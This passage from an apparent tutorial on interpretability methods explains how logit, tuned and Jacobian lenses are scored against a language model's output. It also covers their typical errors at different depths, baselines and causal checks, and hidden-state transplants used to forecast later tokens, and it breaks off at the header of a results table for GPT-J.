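A lens's perplexity mixes its own errors with the model's, so it means little without the final layer's perplexity for comparison. If texts like the one in the example continue with "Paris" 70% of the time, "Rome" 20% of the time, and so on, exactly as the model predicts, the perplexities from early layer to final layer are 7.96, 2.90, 2.43 and 2.39. The gap between a layer and the final layer, in bits, here equals the average KL divergence. The two differ when the model is wrong about the text. For example, if the next word is "Rome", the middle layer has a surprise of 1.15 bits and the final layer 2.32, so the lens scores better than the model it is supposed to describe.

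Entropy doesn't compare the lens with anything:

H(q) = −Σ q(v) log₂ q(v)

Entropy measures how evenly the lens spreads its probability. In the table, the early and middle layers have almost the same entropy, although the middle layer is much closer to the output. When entropy falls from one layer to the next, the readout has become more definite, but it may have settled on the wrong token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) plots entropy and KL divergence side by side. The paper examines models such as QwQ-32B when their input is a blend of several candidate tokens instead of one chosen token. Its KL divergence compares the run on the blend with a run on the top token alone, so a low value means that blending made little difference. It doesn't measure how well the lens predicts the output.

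Another option is to compare hidden states directly. Yom Din and colleagues did this with r², the share of variance in the later layer's hidden state that their matrix explains, averaged over all coordinates. However, two hidden states can be close and still decode differently. *Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026), a course project, extrapolated from the hidden states at two consecutive steps of a mathematical solution to predict the state at the next step. With an unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the predicted state was closest to the correct step in 70.2% of cases, but its top token matched that of the true state only 19.1% of the time, and the KL divergence was 4.58 nats. The unembedding is much more sensitive to some directions than others, and the errors evidently lay along sensitive ones. After training that encouraged straighter paths from step to step, the predicted state was closest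 to the correct step in 92.2% of cases, and the top tokens matched in 93.4%.

### Bias, calibration and settling depth

Lens bias compares averages. Belrose and colleagues average the model's probability for each token over all positions in a dataset, do the same for the lens, and compute

D(p̄ ‖ q̄)

where p̄ and q̄ are the two averages. Their motive is a betting argument. Suppose we want to read a lens's predictions, layer by layer, as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational belief shouldn't change in a direction that one can foresee. If a layer always gives "the" too little probability, anyone who knows this can bet on "the" against the lens and expect to profit.

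A lens can have zero bias and still be wrong at every position. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1 at one position and the reverse at another, and the lens swaps the two probabilities each time. Averaged over both positions, the model and the lens each give both tokens 0.5, so the bias is zero, but the average KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The bias is never larger than the average divergence, so a large bias does show that a lens is inaccurate.

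Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the positions where a lens gives its top token about 70%, that token should turn out correct about 70% of the time. The usual summary sorts positions into groups by confidence and computes

Σ (n_g / n) |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of positions in group g and n is the total. A reader who wants to use the probabilities in a readout, and not just the ranking, needs this score to be low. "Correct" may refer to the model's prediction or to the text, and a report has to say which.

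Pal and colleagues grouped forecasts by the model's confidence instead of the lens's. When the model gave its prediction a probability below 30%, their best method forecast the token after next correctly 26% of the time. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, through 57% and 77%, to 95% when that probability was above 90%. Users can judge from these results which forecasts to rely on, but the results aren't a calibration score in the sense above, because they don't test the forecasting method's own probabilities.

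A last measure asks at what depth the top token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues call this the prediction depth:

the smallest l such that argmax qₘ(v) = argmax p(v) for every layer m ≥ l

In the example, the top token goes from "the" to "Rome" to "Paris" and stays there, so the prediction depth is the late layer. If prediction depth tracks difficulty, questions that the model learns late in training should also be settled in late layers. To test this, the team used 143 checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia 12B. For each multiple-choice question, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed, and correlated it with the prediction depth in the finished model. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks in their table, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the tasks and a negative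 correlation on two.

Prediction depth can shift by many layers when a tiny change flips a near tie, like the one in the middle layer. It also depends on the lens as much as on the model, because a translator that has learned to approximate the later layers' computation will make the model appear to settle on its output early.

### Choices that change the score

A lens can be scored, as it can be trained, against either the model's output or the true text, but only a score against the output shows how well the lens describes the model. Balcells and colleagues knew the true probabilities behind their sequences, so they could measure each layer's KL divergence from those instead. They plotted this divergence against the error of a probe for the unseen state of the process that generated the sequences. With natural text, nobody knows the true distribution, and researchers have only the one word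 that followed.

A trained lens should be tested on text it wasn't trained on. Belrose and colleagues used separate slices of the validation data for training and evaluation, and *What do your logits know?* trained on one split of a corpus and evaluated on 16.4 million tokens from another. This keeps memorisation from inflating the score, but the lens may still do worse on a different subject, language or format, so the evaluation text should also resemble the text the lens will be used on.

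Filtering the test positions can raise a lens's score considerably. Pal and colleagues trained and tested only at positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. This simplified the analysis and is a reasonable way to study what a hidden state can contain, but such positions tend to be easier, so their accuracies don't apply to positions chosen at random. Suppose a lens agrees with the model at 80% of the positions the model gets right and at 40% of the rest. If the model is right half the time, agreement across all positions is 60%, but a test on the filtered positions would give 80%.

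A lens's score can also depend on where the context comes from. In fixed text, each position follows words that a person wrote, even if the model would have generated different ones. In free generation, the context includes words the model generated earlier, and a lens that scores well on encyclopedia articles may score higher or lower there. The decoding method limits how often a lens can predict the word that appears. With greedy decoding, a perfect lens always predicts it. If the model samples from the distribution in the example, it writes "Paris" only 70% of the time, so even a perfect lens is right only 70% of the time.

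An average over all positions gives a lot of weight to easy tokens. In the test set of Pal and colleagues, 59.8% of GPT-J's next tokens had fewer than four characters and 14.5% were punctuation. A lens may do well on commas and word endings but badly on names and numbers. If 60% of positions are easy, and a lens agrees with the model at 95% of those but only 20% of the others, its overall agreement is 65%, which describes neither group. Separate scores for different kinds of token, or for different levels of model confidence, would show the difference.

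Choosing the layer after seeing the results can also mislead. In *Silent Dissent*, an alternative rule for choosing layers selected layer 62 of Qwen3.6-27B, near the output. The main score there was 0.73, higher than under the adopted rule. But the Jacobian lens scored only 0.06 higher than the logit lens, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.13, because the logit lens could also read the concept near the output. Selecting by the main score alone would have picked the worst layer for comparing the lenses.

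Some differences between published scores come from how they were measured. Belrose and colleagues included the model's last layer in the lens for GPT-Neo, left it out for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, and tried both for BLOOM, so their curves can't be used to rank the model families. Divergence per token also isn't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Dividing the total divergence by the text's length in bytes avoids this problem. Measured this way, reusing LLaMA's translators on Vicuna led to a loss of 0.3 bits per byte in the worst case, or about 1.2 bits per token at the four bytes per token typical of English.

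### How certain the score itself is

Yom Din and colleagues scored one random position in each of 3,000 sentences, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points for an agreement of 30%. Scoring every position would not add information in proportion to the number of positions, because neighbouring positions share most of their context. Belrose and colleagues used 16.4 million tokens, or about 8,000 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so their precision is somewhere between that of 8,000 and 16.4 million independent samples.

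The standard remedy is to resample whole prompts. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared its lenses on 569 segments from 100 prompts. For each of 1,000 resamples, it drew prompts with replacement and kept each prompt's segments together. The spread of the resulting scores reflects how much they depend on which prompts were in the test. *Silent Dissent* grouped its data by concept, since many of its trials shared one. Qwen3.5-4B had only 18 distinct concepts, and the interval for its main score ran from 0.67 to 0.92. Of the paper's 15 tests, 14 still supported its hypotheses after a correction for multiple testing.

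Resampling prompts doesn't show how a score would change with a different lens. *Silent Dissent* used a Jacobian lens that it had refitted for Gemma. With a published lens fitted to the base model, its main score was lower, at 0.105, but still above zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a tuned lens for Pythia on 100 million tokens of web text with a newer optimiser, and compared it with the one EleutherAI had released. The two lenses' layer-by-layer scores for reading out answers were closely aligned, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. These scores are averages, so the lenses could still give different top tokens on individual prompts, and a claim about a single readout needs its own check.

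### Baselines

Whether a top-1 agreement of 30% is good depends on how well the model's output can be predicted without the hidden state. The simplest comparison uses token frequency. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the ten most frequent tokens make up about 34% of Pythia 6.9B's final predictions and more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens in early layers. A lens that produced only those ten tokens could therefore agree with the model at up to about a third of positions.

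For KL divergence, the corresponding baseline gives the same distribution at every position, and the best such distribution is the model's own average, p̄. This baseline ignores its input, yet it has exactly zero bias and is perfectly calibrated against the model's predictions. For example, if it always gives "the" a probability of 5%, the model also gives "the" 5% on average. Low bias and good calibration are therefore evidence of a useful lens only if the lens's KL divergence is also well below this baseline's.

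A bigram model is a stronger baseline. It predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a large body of text. Pal and colleagues built one from 900,000 documents, and it scored 20.1% on their test for the token after next. A lens that does no better may have picked up only common word pairs.

Trained lenses need a further check, because the translator can do some of the predicting itself. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) trained a tuned lens directly on the input embeddings, before any layer had run. The surprisal (negative log probability) the lens gave each token had a correlation of more than 0.90 with a bigram model's, so the translator must have learned to predict the next token from the current token's embedding. The paper concludes that the logit lens may be too weak and miss many intermediate predictions, while the tuned lens may be too strong and find some that aren't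 there. Reports of a tuned lens's accuracy at layer 5 should also give its accuracy on the embeddings, because only the difference can be due to the first five layers.

Comparing the full tuned lens with a bias-only lens, which has the learned vector bₗ but no matrix Aₗ, helps separate the effects of the translator's two parts. If the bias-only lens does nearly as well, most of the logit lens's error was a constant offset. Any large improvement from the full lens over the bias-only lens comes from the matrix.

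### Do the lens and the model rely on the same features?

All the scores so far compare the lens's output with the model's. A lens could match the model while relying on features that the model ignores, because features in text tend to occur together. If French place names often appear near French personal names, a lens might predict "Paris" from the personal names while the model uses something else. Barez and colleagues classify both the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational for this reason.

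Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this problem by changing hidden states. They began by finding the directions that matter most to the lens, with a method they call causal basis extraction. To measure the importance of a direction v, a vector of length 1, they erase it. Each hidden state has some value along v, and they replace that value with its average over the dataset. They chose the average over zero because zero may be an abnormal value. If a direction's value always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero gives the model an input it has never encountered, but setting it to 10 removes only the variation. The influence of v on a function f is then

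σ(v; f) = E[D(f(h) ‖ f(h′))]

where h is the original hidden state, h′ is the one with v erased, and E is the average over the data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the tuned lens at one layer as f, and search for the direction with the greatest influence on its output.
2. Search for the most influential direction at right angles to the first.
3. Continue in this way, keeping each new direction at right angles to all earlier ones.
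4. Sort the directions by influence, since the search is imperfect and sometimes finds a stronger direction after a weaker one.

They ran the search on 131,072 tokens held in memory at once. Up to this point, they had examined only the lens. They then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states at every position simultaneously, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

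For layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model, so there was no sign that the lens relied on spurious features. But even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses some information that has little effect on the lens.

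Even if erasing directions has effects of similar relative size on the lens and the model, those effects could be opposite. For example, erasing a direction could make "Paris" more likely under the lens and less likely in the model. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues measured stimulus-response alignment. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and, at one position at a time, replaced the hidden state's values along them with values from a different, randomly chosen input. The replacement values are realistic because the model produced them. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's output, and the response is the change in the model's output.

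Each change is a set of differences in log probability, one for each token. To compare the two sets, the team subtracts each set's weighted average and computes a weighted cosine, which is 1 if the changes have the same direction and −1 if they have opposite directions. The weights are the model's original probabilities, so that thousands of rare tokens don't dominate. For example, suppose that in the lens, the replacement lowers the log probability of "Paris" by 1 bit and raises that of "Rome" by 1 bit, and in the model it lowers "Paris" by half a bit and raises "Rome" by 1 bit. With the final distribution from the table as weights, the alignment is 0.99. If the model's changes had the opposite signs, it would be −0.99.

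In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, as expected, since the model has little opportunity to change its output after a late layer. At every layer, alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This supports the tuned lens, because a translator that had learned its own shortcuts should have lowered the alignment.

These tests are stronger evidence than any accuracy score, but they cover small models from 2023. As Belrose and colleagues acknowledge, the search takes a lot of compute on a large model because it finds thousands of directions one after another for each layer. The tests also don't establish whether the top token in a middle layer's readout is a step in the model's computation. They show that the lens and the final output depend on the same parts of the hidden state, which could be true even if the lens predicts the final output without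 reflecting the model's intermediate steps.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* shows that a lens can be better at predicting the output but worse at choosing where to intervene. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state to push the model towards some output, and it works much better at some layers than at others. The researchers tried steering at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to find the best one for each of five kinds of task, then checked whether each lens would have picked it. The tuned lens was better at reading answers in the middle layers. On geography questions at layer 22, for instance, it scored 0.698 against 0.260 for the logit lens. But the logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of the five tasks, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, steering at the layer the tuned lens picked had 8% of the effect of steering at the best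 layer. The paper attributes this to the logit lens measuring what steering itself uses. Anyone choosing a layer for an intervention should therefore test the intervention, even if the lens predicts the output well.

### What to report

Barez and colleagues recommend that interpretability research report unfavourable metrics and failures along with the successes. For a claim about how well a lens predicts the output, a trustworthy report includes:

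- the model, the layers and how the researchers chose them, and which fitted copy of the lens they used
- the text used for fitting and for testing, and any filter on positions
- whether the target is the model's output or the true text, and whether the model wrote the context itself
- top-1 agreement and KL divergence at every layer, with the direction of the divergence and its units
- the same scores for a frequency or bigram baseline, for the logit lens and, if the lens is trained, for a lens on the input embeddings
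- separate results for easy and hard tokens
- intervals that treat each prompt as one unit, and results from more than one fit of a trained lens
- an intervention on the hidden state, if the claim is that the model uses what the lens shows

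## Finding and correcting the errors a lens makes at each depth

Low top-1 agreement at a layer shows that a lens has failed there, but not what to do about it. The readout may be noise, a repeat of the word the model has just read, or English words when the text is Chinese. These errors have different causes and tend to appear at different depths, so it helps to identify the error before training a new lens.

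### Noise in the early layers

In the simplest case of noise, the lens spreads its probability over almost the entire vocabulary. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Over the first half of the layers, the entropy of the lens's output was around 14 bits, compared with about 15 for an even spread over all the tokens. Noise can also appear as a definite but meaningless top token. On one prompt that required several steps of reasoning, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports logit lens readouts below layer 58 that include fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

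A noisy readout can mean that the hidden state lacks the information, or that it holds the information in coordinates the unembedding can't decode. A trained lens can help to distinguish the two. The learned map in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* made middle-layer readouts several times more accurate, so wrong coordinates had caused much of the failure. The gain may differ in ordinary models, because this one had only 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and its training included penalties that push many internal values towards 0 or 1. The results also come from a single training run.

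The same paper decoded what each of the model's 18,432 feed-forward units adds to the residual stream. With the logit lens, 38.7% of the units gave a recognisable category of word. Counting units that did so with either the logit lens or a learned map raised the share to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one middle layer. Part of the increase may be luck, because each unit had two chances instead of one. A learned map can also give a worse result for a unit that the logit lens already decodes well, because training fits the map to the whole layer.

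One quick check for noise is to run the lens on unrelated prompts. If "Manhattan" ranks 40th for a prompt about Madison Square Garden and 45th for prompts about cooking, we can learn almost nothing about the first prompt from its rank. Another check is to compare lenses. In layers 0–33 of a Claude model, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found almost no top-1 agreement between any two of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, and concluded that none of them gave meaningful readouts there. It may be best not to use a lens at such layers.

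### Readouts that repeat the input

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022. For "Madison Square Garden is located in", the lens would then show "in" at the final position instead of "New". In the smallest BLOOM model, the lens often gave the input token a very high probability, so discarding low-confidence predictions wouldn't remove the error.

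If a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, decoding its hidden state tends to return the input token until the layers have added enough to outweigh that token's embedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and its hidden states lost most of their resemblance to the input after the first layer.

To check for an echo, we can count how often the lens's top token is the current input token and compare that with how often the model's final prediction is. Some repetition is genuine, since a text may say "very very". The error is most misleading in copying tasks, where an echo of the prompt can look like an early prediction of the answer, so test prompts should have answers that don't appear in them. A quick fix is to ignore the current token when ranking the others, but this also hides any real prediction of a repeat. If the echo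 persists through many layers, a translator is a better fix.

### Tokens that are always too likely or too unlikely

A lens can give plausible words and still favour some of them whatever the context. Belrose and colleagues measured this lens bias at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B as the divergence between the model's average distribution and the lens's. For the logit lens it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they had kept the model's last layer in the lens. A bias of 4 bits means that, for tokens drawn at the model's own average rates, the lens's average probability is typically 16 times too low. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, was only 0.0068 bits.

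One cause is that later layers add a vector whose average isn't zero. Leaving out a single layer usually does little harm. When Belrose and colleagues removed each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn, only removing the first noticeably hurt the predictions. But the logit lens leaves out all the remaining layers at once. If each of 20 layers adds 0.5 along the same direction, removing one takes away 0.5, while removing all 20 takes away 10. If the missing vector would have raised the logit of "the" by 3 relative to other tokens, the lens understates the odds of "the" by a factor of about 20 at every position in any text.

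We can test for this cause without training anything. We average the difference between the final hidden state and the one at the layer of interest over a few thousand positions, add that average to each hidden state at that layer, and decode again. If the bias falls sharply, a constant correction may be enough.

The rogue dimensions described above, also called outlier dimensions, bias the lens in another way. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one of size 200 and the rest of typical size 1. The standard deviation is then about 3.3 instead of 1, so the final normalisation shrinks the other entries to less than a third of their usual size. This reduces the logit differences that depend on those entries. If the unembedding also gives weight to the outlier, the outlier raises or lowers the same tokens' logits at every position. The lens makes errors when an outlier is present at a middle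 layer but not at the last one, or the reverse.

Plotting the variance of each dimension by layer makes outlier dimensions easy to find. One can then replace their values with their last-layer averages before decoding, and see whether the readout improves. One should change only the copy of the hidden state that goes to the lens. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing an outlier from the model itself drastically reduced its performance.

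The remaining cause is drift, in which directions gradually change their meaning from layer to layer. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues flatten each layer's covariance matrix into a list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between two layers' lists. Outlier dimensions can hide drift. If two dimensions have variances of 4 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 4 at another, with no correlation between them, the similarity is 0.47. Adding a third dimension with a variance of 100 at both layers raises it to 0.999, although the first two have changed as much as before. The team therefore removed the outliers in Pythia 12B before concluding that its layers drift apart.

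Correcting drift requires the matrix in a tuned lens. It makes sense to try the constant first and then the outlier correction, because an improvement from either shows what was wrong. A full translator can correct all three problems, but its improvement doesn't show which of them were present.

### Why a biased readout is not a belief being updated

The betting argument of Belrose and colleagues, described above, shows that the successive readouts of a biased lens can't be interpreted as a rational forecast being updated on new evidence. A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Averaged over many positions, each layer should therefore give a token the same probability as the last layer does.

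Suppose a middle layer assigns "the" an average probability of 2%, while the final layer assigns it 6%, and about 6% of the tokens in the text are "the". A ticket that pays $1 if the next token is "the", priced at the middle layer's probability, costs 2 cents on average. Someone who buys a ticket at each of 1,000 positions pays about $20 and receives about $60, without looking at the text.

The argument shows that the logit lens's probabilities can't be those of a rational forecaster. The hidden state could still contain such probabilities if the lens is decoding them wrongly. A readout with low bias isn't necessarily a belief either, since the constant baseline described earlier has no bias.

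A stricter test is whether the readouts change predictably within a particular kind of text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used tuned lenses to follow Pythia 6.9B's answers to questions with fixed options. In sentiment classification, the readouts on average favoured "positive" over "negative" until the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, they leaned towards option A in the middle layers. If the final sentiment answers were more balanced, the shift towards "negative" was predictable from the middle layers. Rational beliefs don't change in a predictable direction, so the tuned lens's low bias on general text doesn't make its readouts behave like rational beliefs on every task.

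Predictions read with the tuned lens can become less accurate in later layers, whereas a belief that responds to evidence should usually become more accurate. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples with wrong answers, then used the tuned lens to measure the models' accuracy on new questions at each layer. In BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, accuracy peaked at about 0.40–0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The later layers presumably followed the false examples, which may be a good way to predict how the text continues but is not a good way to find the correct answer.

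There is better evidence for the weaker claim that each layer slightly improves the prediction on ordinary text. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared what each layer adds with the direction that would increase the model's prediction error fastest. The cosine similarity between the two was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, meaning that what the layer added tended to point away from higher error. The similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were far larger than one would expect from random vectors with as many dimensions. We can therefore describe the readouts as a prediction that the model gradually improves, but we shouldn't treat a rise in probability from 20% to 40% as a measure of new evidence.

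### Frequent words in early tuned-lens readouts

In the early layers, a tuned lens often replaces noise with very common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released for GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B to Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. It sorted the vocabulary by each token's frequency in Wikipedia. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens dominated the first layer's readouts. When one of them ranked first there, the final layer's top token was different about 80% of the time. That figure was close to 100% when the first layer's top token was outside the 100 most frequent.

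The paper interprets these readouts as the model's guesses. Early layers have gathered little context through attention, so token frequency is the best available guide. The many reversals fit this interpretation, because even a well-calibrated guess with 20% probability should be wrong about 80% of the time.

However, the guess could also come from the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the logit lens and tuned lens at layers 0–33 and found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Removing the bias vector reduced the divergence between the two lenses' readouts almost to zero. The tuned lens's advantage at these layers therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every input. If a lens can extract nothing useful from a layer, it does best in training by giving the model's average distribution, in which common words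 rank highest. We would therefore see frequent words whether the early layers were guessing or contained no readable prediction.

For Pythia, a constant probably doesn't fully explain the early readouts. If the lens's choice among the ten common tokens were unrelated to the text, it would match the final prediction no more often than the most common of those tokens appears there. About 20% of the early choices do match, so a single token would have to account for roughly a fifth of all final predictions. That seems unlikely when all ten together make up only about a third. *Bigram Subnetworks* reports a correlation with a bigram model, which also suggests that early readouts depend on the current token. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because rare words are surprising under almost any model of language, including one that always makes the same prediction.

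The preference for common words may come partly from the lens and partly from the model. Part of the bias vector may stand in for what later layers add on average. If so, that part of the preference does belong to the model, but it arises in the later layers and the lens makes it appear at an early one. Adding the measured average of the later updates, as in the test for bias above, would help to settle this. If common words then rise to the top without any training, the later layers supply them.

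*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* offers stronger evidence for its middle-layer readouts. The researchers copied a hidden state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in early layers, Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D, but after a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The first layer at which all of the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were valid options predicted this depth well. This is evidence that the lens shows when the model has narrowed its answer to the valid options, but it doesn't test whether common words at the first layer are guesses.

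We can check whether a readout depends on the text by decoding the bias vector alone and comparing its top tokens with those of the full readout. If the same few tokens rank first at almost every position, the readout probably depends little on the text. One remedy is to divide each token's probability by its average probability under the same lens at the same layer. If "the" has 6% here and 5% on average, its ratio is 1.2, but if "York" has 0.5% here and 0.001% on average, its ratio is 500. The ratios emphasise what is specific to the prompt, but they also exaggerate noise in very rare tokens, so it is best to set a minimum probability. If the full lens doesn't predict the output better than its bias vector alone, the layer is too early to read.

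### English and Latin-script words in the middle layers

In the middle layers, a readout may have the right meaning but be in the wrong language. Wendler and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", which the model had to translate as "花" ("flower"). The team chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly.

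In all three model sizes, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle. The Chinese word's probability grew more slowly, overtook it, and jumped in the last five layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together. The team used the logit lens because a tuned lens would tend to replace "flower" with "花" and hide the English stage.

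Later work found that the effect varies between models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) looked for English equivalents of words models generated in other languages, such as "vegetables" before the Dutch "groenten". English appeared most often in Gemma-2-27b and least often in Aya-23-35B. The paper suggests that Aya's more multilingual training data may explain the difference. Some of the apparent English came from words like "water", which is spelled the same in Dutch.

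In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for scripts. They asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger", "kaduva", in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters before the Devanagari output appeared. They then measured how often a romanised piece ranked first with a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers of newer models. Such pieces appeared in Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts, including Greek and Arabic, and the other models showed the same pattern.

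One interpretation is that English, or the Latin script, serves as a shared working language. In the strong version, the model translates its input into English, processes it, and translates the result back. Wendler and colleagues propose a weaker version, in which the middle layers represent concepts that are partly independent of any language but lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages.

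The other interpretation is that the vocabulary produces the effect. A lens can only display tokens, so even a representation of "flower" that belonged to no language would have to appear as a word in some language. The lens may show English simply because the English token vectors are nearest. Tokenization can also favor Latin letters in the readout, which need not reflect the model's processing. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 2 for their example because newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, break Devanagari characters into pieces that are hard to read in a lens. Missing tokens can't explain the results of Wendler and colleagues, however, because every Chinese word in their test had its own token.

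Interventions give some support to the idea that Latin script has a special role. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the hidden states for Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in romanised form, then used the difference between the two averages to steer models. Steering towards Latin also worked on scripts they hadn't used to compute the difference, such as Greek and Thai. Steering away from Latin sometimes moved the output towards various scripts, with Polish shifting towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai. They also copied the outputs of individual attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, between runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying five heads throughout generation switched the output from Latin to Devanagari every time. They found no similarly small set of heads for Latin script.

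These results suggest that models need a specific mechanism to produce non-Latin scripts but not Latin script. They don't show that the romanised word in a readout is a step towards the answer, because none of the interventions changed that word separately from the output script. A more direct test would remove only the component that distinguishes "flower" from "花" in the middle layers and leave what they share. If the model still wrote "花" as reliably as before, the English in the readout would only reflect how the lens displays the hidden state.

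Until someone has run such a test on the model in question, finding "flower" in a middle layer is good evidence that the model represents the concept but weak evidence that it is working in English. Anyone searching for a concept should also look for its translations and romanised forms, and check how the tokenizer splits each one. Measurements of how much English appears should exclude words that share a spelling or a first token with their English equivalents, as Wendler and colleagues did for languages other than Chinese.

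### The last layers

Near the output, the errors above mostly disappear because the lens has little computation left to omit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all converged on the model's next token in the final few layers. Their agreement there is no evidence that they are right about earlier layers. As the readouts converge on the next token, a concept the model was using may also drop down the ranking, so its absence from a late readout doesn't show that the model never represented it.

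Decoding single units can still fail at the end of the network. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, only about 10% of the last layer's feed-forward units gave a recognisable category of word. The learned map there was close to the identity, so the low figure can't be due to wrong coordinates. These units make small adjustments to many tokens at once, which a list of top tokens summarises poorly. Measuring how much each unit changes the difference between the logits of two candidates, such as "Paris" and "Rome", is more informative.

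## Forecasting the next few tokens from one hidden state

The readouts so far all predict the next token (N=0). After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City", and Pal and colleagues asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York" and "City" too. The logit lens can't be used to test this, because the state may hold "York" in a form that the unembedding can't decode. The last layer's state at "in" only has to produce "New", and GPT-J computes its prediction of "York" one position later. The team therefore compared four decoders, each starting from the hidden state at one layer and position.

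### Two linear maps

The most direct method is a linear map from the hidden state to one logit per vocabulary token:

softmax(G h) ≈ p_N

Here h is the hidden state at "in" after some layer, and p_N is the distribution that GPT-J produces N positions later, after appending its own tokens. For N=1, the map must turn the state at "in" into the distribution that GPT-J computes at "New". The matrix G is as large as an unembedding matrix, and each layer and each N needs its own G.

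The second method predicts a hidden state instead of logits:

F h ≈ h′_N

where h′_N is the last layer's hidden state N positions later. GPT-J's own normalisation and unembedding then decode the result. This extends the tuned lens and the regression of Yom Din and colleagues, which map to a later layer at the same position, to a later position as well. Because F reuses the model's decoder, it is only as large as a tuned lens's matrix for one layer. In practice the two maps performed similarly, and reusing the decoder helped slightly near the last layer.

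Neither map receives the token "New". If either forecasts "York", it must have used information in the hidden state at "in", together with what it learned in training about which words follow which.

### Two transplants

A linear map finds only what a single matrix can extract. GPT-J's own later layers can do more, so the other two methods use them as the decoder. The first of these puts the hidden state into a fixed, unrelated prompt:

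1. Run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the hidden state at "in" after, say, layer 14.
2. Run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" followed by an opening quotation mark. At the last token, after layer 14, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
3. Run the remaining layers. The prediction at that position is the forecast for N=0, which should be "New".
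4. Append "New", keep the transplanted state in place, and take the prediction at "New". This is the forecast for N=1, which should be "York".
5. Append "York" and take the forecast for N=2, which should be "City".

The appended tokens come from GPT-J's run on the original prompt, even if the run with the transplant would have produced different ones. The team tried four unrelated prompts, none of which mentions New York, so information about New York can enter only through the transplanted state and the appended tokens.

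If this fails, the state may still hold the later words in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out. The fourth method therefore trains the prompt. It replaces the words with a soft prompt, ten vectors that needn't correspond to real tokens, and adjusts them by gradient descent while GPT-J stays frozen. The loss is the KL divergence between the distribution in the transplanted run and the one in the original run. Each layer gets its own soft prompt. Ten vectors contain only 40,960 numbers, too few to store many word pairs, but they can make GPT-J apply what it has already learned about such pairs. Prompts trained on N=1 worked best and also forecast well at other distances, but prompts trained on other distances did poorly at N=1.

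*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general version of the transplant that lets one choose the receiving prompt, position, layer and model, and transform the state before inserting it. It also explains that moving the state cuts it off from the original prompt, so no more information can reach it from there. But the layers that run after the transplant can add information. A state that held only "New" might still lead to "York", because GPT-J's later layers can complete the phrase.

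### Results on GPT-J

Pal and colleagues took their data from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J. They used 100,000 token positions to train the linear maps, 10,000 of those to train the prompts, and another 1,000 for testing. Test positions had an average of 535 tokens of context. They applied each method at all 28 layers and for N from 0 to 3. Their table gives the best result for each method and distance. The version below shows top-1 agreement with GPT-J's greedy continuation, with surprisal in brackets (lower is better).

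| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
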